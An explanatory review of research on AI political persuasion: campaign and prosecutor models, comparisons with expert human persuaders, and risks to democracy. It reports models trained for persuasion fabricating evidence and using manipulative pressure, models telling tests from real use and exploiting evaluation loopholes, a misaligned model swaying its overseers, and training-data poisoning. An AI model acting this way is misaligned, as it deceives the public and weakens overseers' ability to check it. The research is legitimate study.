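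Reward-model selection leaves the persuading model unchanged. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when audience feedback changes the model itself. The title refers to competitive success that makes behaviour less honest or less safe.

The researchers used two open models, Qwen and Llama, with about 8 billion parameters each. For each of 1,024 real American candidates, each model read a biography and wrote two campaign statements. Twenty simulated voters, each played by GPT-4o-mini with a particular life story, then commented on the statements and chose between them. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the statements that most voters preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' comments, so that it might learn why a statement had won. Both methods are simple relatives of reinforcement learning, since the model learns from its own successful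 attempts.

El and Zou then had the trained and untrained models write statements for 1,024 other candidates. The win rate in the table is how often simulated voters preferred the trained model's statement, with 50% meaning a tie. The other columns show the share of statements GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Model and training | Win rate | Disinformation | Populist rhetoric |
|---|---|---|---|
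| Qwen, winning statements | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, winning statements and comments | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, winning statements | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, winning statements and comments | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the gain comes from Llama and the two increases come from Qwen. The Llama version that gained 4.9 points produced 26% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric. These increases are relative. In absolute terms, disinformation rose by a little over one statement in every hundred, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful and keep to the biography.

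The rise in disinformation also depended on who the simulated voters were. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by facts such as age, education and income, the trained models won more often than before, but disinformation did not increase on average. It fell by 12% in one version and rose by 2% to 8% in the others. Populist rhetoric increased with both groups of voters, by an average of 19% with the group described only by such facts.

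The populism result is therefore more reliable, but it is also harder to interpret. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a powerful defender of the Constitution, while the trained models said he was opposing an assault on it by the "radical progressive left". El and Zou consider such language a failing because it oversimplifies, erodes trust in institutions and divides people into "us" and "them", but many politicians use it sincerely. The experiment does show a model moving towards more hostile language because it won approval, even though no one had asked for the hostility.

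Simulated voters are a poor substitute for real ones in this setting. They may favour a style of writing that resembles their own. As El and Zou acknowledge, real people can also draw on outside knowledge and punish a candidate for making things up, which could weaken the incentive to fabricate. The team tested one of its models on people, but with product descriptions rather than campaign statements. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. This suggests that simulated audiences can predict some human preferences, though choosing between two product descriptions is easier to simulate than changing a political opinion.

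When El and Zou tried to repeat the election training on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the job because of its political content. The open models had no such restriction.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated juror

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to play the prosecutor in criminal cases from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A larger model played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue for conviction. After each turn, the juror reported its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's training score was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

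Giving a model a fixed list of evidence makes invention easier to detect, because any evidence it cites that isn't on the list counts as fabricated. A political conversation has no such list, so a checker has to search the web and may still be unsure whether the evidence was invented.

Training made the prosecutor far more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who began at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller of the two main models raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after it. Fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six, and the number of different manipulative strategies per case rose by more than a quarter. These strategies included misrepresenting real evidence and what Wei and colleagues call belief coercion, though their example, "I urge you to update your belief", sounds more like pressure than coercion.

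After training against the stubborn juror, the model used false information in nearly all cases, compared with 73% after training against a juror who started out undecided. This behaviour also carried over to settings the model had not trained on, including one where it advised a patient about nutrition.

In these trials, unlike in the political experiments, false claims were associated with successful persuasion. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts and found that fabrication, misrepresentation and belief coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind. Logical argument was too, but the scoring did not favour it over the others. The fixed list of evidence may explain part of the difference. A prosecutor that has used everything on the list can add new evidence only by inventing it, while a political chatbot can usually find another true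 fact about housing or tax. The juror was also a language model, and the same model judged which strategies the prosecutor had used, so these findings need testing with people.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise its own false claims. They took fabricated claims from the prosecutor's speeches and separately asked the prosecutor model whether each was a true fact about the case. They classed a claim as deception if the model correctly answered no, and as hallucination if it answered yes. They found both. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the model became worse at recognising them, especially when the researchers asked in the middle of its argument. Training for persuasion had apparently damaged the ability the model would need to correct itself.

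## How AI compares with expert human persuaders

Campaigns already pay people to change minds, so the danger of a persuasive chatbot depends partly on how it compares with the people it could replace. A chatbot that is only as persuasive as a skilled canvasser mainly makes the same work cheaper, but if it is more persuasive, a rival campaign can't catch up by hiring better staff.

### Ordinary people as opponents

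Early studies compared AI with members of the public and had mixed results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans each debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation.

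When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when two people debated without them. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to 64%. Without the facts, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The original article concluded that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) softened that conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. With the error corrected, the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information is not statistically significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04), so the information may have helped very little. That would fit the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which personalisation never added more than one point.

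Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave human persuaders a stronger incentive. Participants took a ten-question quiz, with two possible answers to each question, while chatting with a persuader who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

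Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% when it was a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did significantly better than people only when it argued for wrong answers. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

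Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. But when Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the messages together, length did not explain Claude's lead. Words of complete certainty, such as "totally", explained a small part of it. The researchers are cautious about this finding because they counted such words without examining how the persuaders used them. Still, people may respond to an AI's confidence as well as to its facts.

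### Champions and professionals

Unlike those two teams, Hackenburg and colleagues tested people who persuade for a living or compete at it. In their 2026 experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with human or AI partners. Most conversations were about one of ten UK policies, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles. The researchers instructed the AI models to argue with facts, using the most persuasive prompt from 2025.

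| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

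The random laypeople were ordinary Prolific users. The tournament winners came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 users who competed over four rounds to persuade strangers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and half had held more than about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

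The researchers offered the experts money for being persuasive. The four most persuasive people in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, as did the top four tournament winners. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus averaging £8 to £8.50 per conversation, based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The debaters chose the ten policies by voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

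The AI still beat every group. The debaters, who prepared the most, came closest to matching it. The canvassers' result is the least informative about what professionals can do, because they had no paid preparation and no practice with the text format, which differs from their usual work.

These averages could hide a few people who are as persuasive as the AI. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each layperson and debater separately, counting debaters twice if they returned for a second experiment. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in those experiments. Their method pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been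 as persuasive as the AI.

The AI's lead was larger among people who initially favoured the policy less. It was 8.7 points at the lower quarter of initial ratings and 3.7 at the upper quarter. As in the election experiments, people who already agreed may have had little room to raise their ratings.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

To test whether people could learn to match the AI by studying it, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its prompt. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

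After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI's lead over debaters in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The 4.1 is not comparable with the 4.6 in the table, which averages the AI's results across experiments.

In the same experiment, the researchers limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. The debaters had originally taken about 95 seconds to write a reply averaging 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. The limited version waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words.

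Because models follow instructions about length only loosely, the researchers reset each model's target every day:

next target = (debaters' average − share of sample collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected)

Suppose the debaters' average is 50 words, and a model has averaged 56 words over the first 40% of the sample. Its next target is (50 − 0.4 × 56) ÷ 0.6 = 46 words. This method matches the average length, but individual messages can still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

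With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one. Matching champion debaters would still be valuable to a campaign, because it could run thousands of slow chatbots but could not hire that many debaters.

### Whether facts explain the lead

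The limits also reduced the number of claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. This supports the 2025 experiments' suggestion that AI persuades people by supplying many facts quickly.

Participants' ratings support the same conclusion. When the researchers slowed the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how understood people felt and how enjoyable the AI was to talk to fell only about half as much. Across the human and AI groups, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

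But the tie with the debaters is harder to explain. The analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling should add about the same amount of persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, came with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the slowed AI's 12 claims should have put it three or four points ahead of the coached debaters, who made only four or five claims per conversation.

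The debaters may have chosen better facts, or something else about their messages may have compensated. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and included the slowed AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though this could also be due to chance. The number of facts may therefore explain much of the difference between a fast AI and a slow one, but it may not fully explain how either compares with a person.

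The limits also changed several things at once. A short message leaves less room to explain a point or answer an objection, and someone may lose interest during a 92-second wait. To isolate the effect of facts, researchers would have to vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same. The experiment does show that the AI's lead depended on writing more, and faster. This may help explain why GPT-4 without personal information did not clearly beat ordinary people in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more.

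### Donations to charity

The researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give away money, since people can change a survey rating without giving anything up. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of these canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, or had an unrelated conversation. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

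In the June version of the paper, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked to Claude gave 17.2 pence more. Claude's effect was nearly three times as large, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. The difference of 10.8 pence between Claude and the canvassers is less uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

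The experiment provides less evidence about the reasons for this result. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found such facts effective at getting people to act. But participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on qualities its prompt had not mentioned, such as stirring their emotions and helping them plan how to give. Any of these could have contributed to the donations.

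### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants to answer the same questions again, about ten months after most of the policy conversations and about five months after those in the canvasser experiment.

| | Straight after the conversation (pp) | At the follow-up (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

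About 15% of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In the 2025 experiments, about a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. Together, these results suggest that opinions keep drifting back. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and it covers only those who answered.

Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. The researchers detected no remaining effect on how much participants gave.

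However, voters can talk to a chatbot many times, and the experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Whether people notice false claims

People's sense of whether they are being lied to may offer little protection against an inaccurate persuader. The AI models varied widely in accuracy, and some made a much larger share of false claims than the human groups did. But the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied to them. The correlation was 0.05, which means that differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in that feeling.

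Measurement problems could explain some of this. An automated fact-checker makes mistakes, which would weaken any correlation, and a participant who spots a wrong figure might take it for an honest error rather than a lie. Even so, a correlation this close to zero gives little reason to rely on people's suspicion as a safeguard.

People do become warier of an AI when they know enough to recognize that it is wrong. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterward, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This may help explain why Claude's lead over human persuaders, about 13 points on the first question, shrank by roughly one point with each further question.

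Someone who knows the answer to a trivia question can tell immediately that a persuader arguing for a wrong answer is unreliable. But few people know enough about pension spending to spot a false figure during a conversation about the pension age, so a political chatbot can make many errors without most people noticing.

### Typing to paid strangers

Every conversation in these experiments took place in writing, which puts people at a disadvantage. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds amount to about 34 words a minute, far slower than normal speech. The website slowed them further because human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, and the researchers had disabled pasting for everyone to keep out AI-written messages. A campaign worker who texts voters can paste prepared answers, which might close part of the gap.

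Speech could also make the contest more equal. An AI can write 294 words almost instantly, but it has to speak them slowly enough for a person to follow, so a spoken contest might be more like the one in which the AI had to keep to human speed. Human persuaders might also benefit from their voice and physical presence, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

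The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Outperforming an anonymous debater doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend, a family doctor or a local politician whom the listener already trusts.

Participants were also paid for their time, and their policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI's advantage depends on people reading a lot of text, so it may shrink when they aren't paid to do so.

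Finally, participants only rated policies or gave away part of a £1 bonus, a much smaller commitment than a regular donation or a vote. An AI may also have less room to outperform a good canvasser in a contest like Harris versus Trump, where chatbots changed preferences only slightly.

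## Why AI persuasion poses distinctive risks to democratic discourse

Democracies depend on persuasion. Politicians used canvassers, advertisements and talk radio to win over voters long before chatbots existed. Any harm to democracy from AI persuasion would therefore have to come from how AI persuades people or who controls it, not simply from its ability to change political opinions.

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, Argyle (2025) describes an ideal in which people change their opinions through what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". They should accept an argument for its reasons, not because the speaker threatened them, paid them or wore them down. Argyle adds that this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

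No country fully meets that standard, so the fair comparison is with the political media that voters already have.

| | Can reach millions | Answers each person's objections | Opponents can hear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Talk radio | Yes | Only those of callers | Yes |
| Canvasser | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

A chatbot could reach as many people as a broadcast while talking to each one as privately and flexibly as a canvasser at the door. So far, that reach is mostly potential. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes receiving a persuasive message from accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message. According to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, which describes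 the same research, political chatbots have substantially less influence for now because it is hard to get many people to talk to them.

But the older methods are a weak baseline for comparison. Argyle notes that the average persuasive effect of a US political campaign is often zero. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, which is evidence that AI can change more than survey answers.

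### Winning by the number of claims

Chatbots seem to persuade largely by making many factual claims, and few listeners can check those claims during a conversation. If both points are right, a speaker can persuade people without having the better argument. The most persuasive conversations in the 2025 experiments contained about seven inaccurate claims each, and participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing when a partner had given them false information.

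Argyle calls political decisions based on fabricated information a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic government. They damage legitimacy even when the resulting policy is good. If a majority votes for a rent cap because of an invented figure, the vote doesn't show what those voters think of the real policy.

It is less clear whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. Argyle reads the 2025 studies as showing that false claims persuaded people just as well as true ones. But in the third 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate claims were correlated with greater persuasion. If accuracy does help a persuader, competition between campaigns might reward it.

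Making models more accurate would solve only part of the problem. A chatbot can give 25 true facts in favour of a rent cap and none against it, and a tenant who knows two facts against it will probably feel outargued. Human advocates are one-sided too, but they usually run out of material sooner. The obvious remedy is for voters to hear an equally capable advocate for the other side, but that depends on who has access to one.

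### Who decides what the models argue for

The London School of Economics news item *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* quotes Hackenburg and colleagues warning that powerful actors with privileged access to persuasion training could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion and further increase their power. They also warn that actors with little computing power could use the same training to build highly persuasive systems without the safeguards of the large companies.

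If a small group can build a persuasive model, the large companies have less of a monopoly, but more people can misuse the technology. The companies would probably keep some advantage because persuasion training needs data on how conversations change opinions. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, which gives the owners of those systems far more conversations to learn from than any campaign could pay for.

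Even if every party could rent the same model at the same price, the owner would still decide which positions it will argue for and how readily. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found an imbalance in how readily 18 models answered questions about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6% of requests to describe negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 16.9% of such requests about Trump's. For positive effects, they refused 15.8% of requests about Biden's policies and 21.0% about Trump's.

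These were simple questions rather than requests from campaigns, and the models are now more than two years old. Still, a small imbalance could add up. If a model talks to a million voters on behalf of each party and switches 4% of them for one party but 3% for the other, the first party gains 10,000 more switched votes, even though both had equal access to the model.

Newspaper owners have always had power over political opinion, and competition between newspapers limits it. Competition between AI companies may limit it less. When Hewitt and colleagues compared six models from different companies, they found no significant overall differences in how the models changed users' views. This is reassuring because it suggests that no company was pushing its own agenda. But if rival models share a slant, switching between them does little to protect users from it.

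An owner might also lose control of what a model argues for. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might try to persuade its overseers rather than voters. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers may miss dangerous capabilities. Overseers are in a stronger position than voters because they can inspect records, run further tests and consult colleagues, but they give up part of this advantage if they rely on a model's own account of its behaviour. Experiments in which lay people discuss pensions for a few minutes provide little evidence about whether a model could talk specialists out of a safety concern.

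### Arguments that opponents never hear

When a party makes a false claim in a television advertisement, its rivals and journalists can respond, but a chatbot may repeat the claim to a million people in private chats without any opponent learning of it. The party can also use the chatbot to make conflicting promises, for example by telling tenants that a rent cap will cover every flat and landlords that it will contain generous exemptions.

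Canvassers can do this too, but a party needs many of them to reach a large electorate, and any of them might tell a reporter about a dishonest script. Only a few people need to see a chatbot's system prompt.

The argument that AI persuasion poses distinctive risks to democratic discourse rests more on the privacy of chatbot conversations than on direct evidence. The persuasion experiments gave people one side of a question and then measured their opinions, but didn't test how much an opponent's reply would reduce the effect. Personalising the messages made them only slightly more persuasive, so parties may gain little from telling each voter something different. But privacy is a problem even if a chatbot gives everyone the same false figure, because nobody outside the conversation can correct it.

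One advantage of chatbots over doorstep conversations is that they leave a written record. A voter can copy a doubtful claim into a search engine, and a regulator with the right powers could examine thousands of conversations at once. In principle, the public could scrutinise a campaign's chatbots more closely than its canvassers. Whether that happens depends on what records operators have to keep and disclose, and on how well the rules protect voters who revealed their political views in the chat.

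### Manufactured agreement

AI can also distort political debate in public. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in Science) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across several platforms and need little human supervision.

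A swarm of AI accounts used to promote a rent cap might start by joining a parents' forum, a football group and a gardening page, and spend weeks on ordinary conversation. Later, each account would mention the cap in its own words, and others would like the posts. The swarm could track which wording drew the best response and spread it to the other groups. It would look to readers as if people with nothing else in common had reached the same conclusion.

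Agreement is useful evidence only if people have reached it independently. Suppose a voter thinks it equally likely that a cap would or wouldn't reduce the number of flats to let. Ten acquaintances look into the question separately, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. If all ten agree, the odds that they are right are

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If one operator wrote all ten opinions, they are worth no more than one opinion. Even if that operator is as reliable as an acquaintance, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A voter who takes the ten accounts for ten people will be far too confident.

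Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) tried to create the same impression, but often copied and pasted messages, which made them easier to detect. Schroeder and colleagues argue that human-run operations were also slow and expensive. Their main example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

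This example can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the operation failed to change opinions because most people never saw its posts, or because those who did had already made up their minds. Cheaper and better-written posts would not necessarily solve either problem. The 2025 experiments also give reason for doubt, because telling participants that people like them already agreed was less persuasive than the basic prompt. But hearing a chatbot describe a consensus is different from watching one apparently form among people in your gardening group.

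Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms to be worse where platforms reward engagement regardless of who produces it, and milder if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news sources. Platforms have a reason to act if fake accounts drive real users away, though they may prefer to reduce the problem to a tolerable level rather than remove it.

Exposing a swarm wouldn't undo all of the damage. Some operators may welcome exposure because it teaches people to distrust everyone online, and people could then dismiss real users as bots. By then, coordinated abuse might also have driven a journalist or politician out of public life.

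Fake accounts and websites can also influence people who never see them, because a model may repeat fabricated material if its pretraining text includes enough of it. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human visitors. They infer that the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for AI models. An assistant trained on such text could spread the network's message without anyone telling it to persuade.

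### Slanted answers from ordinary assistants

People who open a campaign's chatbot can expect it to take a side, but they may be less careful when they ask a general assistant a question.

Potter and colleagues tested whether such assistants affect voters. In 2024, while Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee, 695 registered US voters each had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden's and Trump's policies. A control group of 240 people wrote down their political thoughts instead. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade, but all three favoured Biden on average, even when talking to Trump supporters.

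Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Neutral participants gave him 4.2 more points and Trump supporters gave him 2.5 more, while Biden supporters' allocation did not change. The effect relative to the control group was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

Potter and colleagues also report a larger effect, an increase in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%. They counted anyone who gave a candidate more than half the points as that candidate's voter, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 became a Biden voter. They also compared the chatbot group only with its own earlier answers, so the smaller estimate, based on comparison with the control group, is more reliable.

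The models' slant may not explain the whole effect. Neutral participants moved furthest after talking to Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, but Trump supporters moved least after talking to it. Some Trump supporters were annoyed by its bias and ended up supporting Trump more strongly. A few participants who moved away from Trump praised their chatbot for being balanced.

An operator can also add a slant deliberately. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and made a final decision. The table shows how the budget shares changed, in percentage points, when the model's slant opposed the participant's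 party.

| Participants and model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes did not differ clearly from those among people who used the neutral model. The differences were clearest on education for both parties, on veterans for Democrats, and on public safety for Republicans.

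In another task, participants asked about unfamiliar subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than standard marriage. Most began by asking what the subject was, as they would with a search engine. The slanted models often moved participants' opinions, but the liberal model increased support for liberal policies no more than the neutral one did. The neutral model also moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, which shows how hard it is to find a neutral baseline.

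Only 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised its bias, and those who did seemed to be influenced just as much. The experiment was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gave some protection. Even so, the result weakens the hope that users will notice a slanted assistant and switch to a competitor.

The slanted models mostly used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. The conservative model talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equality and vulnerable residents. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of framing on its own. Its 336 participants discussed US defence spending with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the question around particular values. The framing significantly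 changed how much they chose to spend.

Correct answers to neutral questions can have a similar effect. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026) explains in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that this happened even when the summaries were factually accurate.

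History teachers and textbooks shape opinions too, and nobody can summarise a war or a budget without choosing what to include. Some of the change in opinion may be what Habermas's ideal requires, if people learned something relevant and revised their views. To separate that kind of influence from a harmful slant, researchers need a standard that doesn't assume one political side is right.

### Deliberative polls as a standard

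Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls. People who disagree about taxes might still agree that such a poll is a fair way to form an opinion, because participants learn about the issue and any who change their minds do so for reasons they recognise.

DeliberationBench compared chatbot conversations with four such polls, held in the US from 2019 to 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. The similarity between the two sets of opinion changes was statistically significant for questions about both US politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group's opinion changes showed no detectable similarity to those in the polls, so the effect seems to have come from discussing the issues rather than from a general drift in public opinion or seeing the questions a second time.

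An average can hide large differences between people. In an invented example, two voters rate a proposal 3 and 7 out of 10. After a deliberative poll they rate it 5 and 7, and after talking to a chatbot they rate it 3 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way, but the voters are closer together after the poll and further apart after the chatbot.

DeliberationBench showed some signs of this pattern. On questions about US politics, the typical spread of opinions (the standard deviation) rose by 0.11 points on the 0–10 scale after chatbot conversations, but had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations.

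Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear more often than a political opponent would, but they did not test this explanation. There is also some evidence that chatbots do not generally harden opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could reduce the strength of people's attitudes but not increase it. Still, people can become less certain without agreeing with the other side, and a deliberative poll lets them hear that side from someone who believes it.

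The standard has limits. Someone has to write the balanced briefings, and old polls become a poor guide when the facts change, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. A model might also give people better information than a poll did, yet be rated worse because its results differ from the poll's. The researchers suggest examining large differences individually, especially if the model's influence would benefit the company that made it.

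They do not recommend training models to match the polls, because that would reward a model for producing the right change in opinion by any method, including deception. The benchmark has so far covered only assistants without instructions to persuade, so its fairly reassuring results don't extend to a campaign's chatbot.

### What citizens could gain

The same technology could help people who struggle to be heard. A tenants' association that can't afford champion debaters can afford a chatbot that argues as well as they do. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that AI tools could widen participation by helping people who lack time or fluency in the language, provided that users disclose the tools and don't impersonate anyone. But landlords can use chatbots too, and once good arguments are cheap for everyone, the advantage may pass to whoever can pay to put them in front of voters.

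AI can also improve political conversations without taking a side. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages during divisive online discussions. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views, though neither changed their policy positions.

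The strongest evidence of a benefit concerns political knowledge. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote. Of those who used chatbots for political information, 87% considered them accurate.

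The team then ran an experiment with 1,147 people to see whether such trust was justified. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and then rated the statements again. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, and they worked about equally well. Chatbot users finished in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

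In a further experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support users' existing beliefs made no detectable difference to what people learned. Hackenburg and colleagues found large effects, but the two teams measured different things. Luettgau and colleagues told the persuasive version to support a randomly chosen viewpoint. If it moved some people towards a true statement and others away from it, those changes would partly cancel out in the average. Hackenburg and colleagues measured movement towards the side the model was arguing for, so shifts in opposite directions did not cancel out.

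Other studies also found that people learn from chatbots. In two US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that ChatGPT users learned about as much as Google users and more than people with no outside help. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 could use a chatbot that discussed their policy priorities. They learned a great deal but did not become more likely to affiliate with a party. A chatbot can apparently inform voters without drawing them to a party, at least when it is designed to do so.

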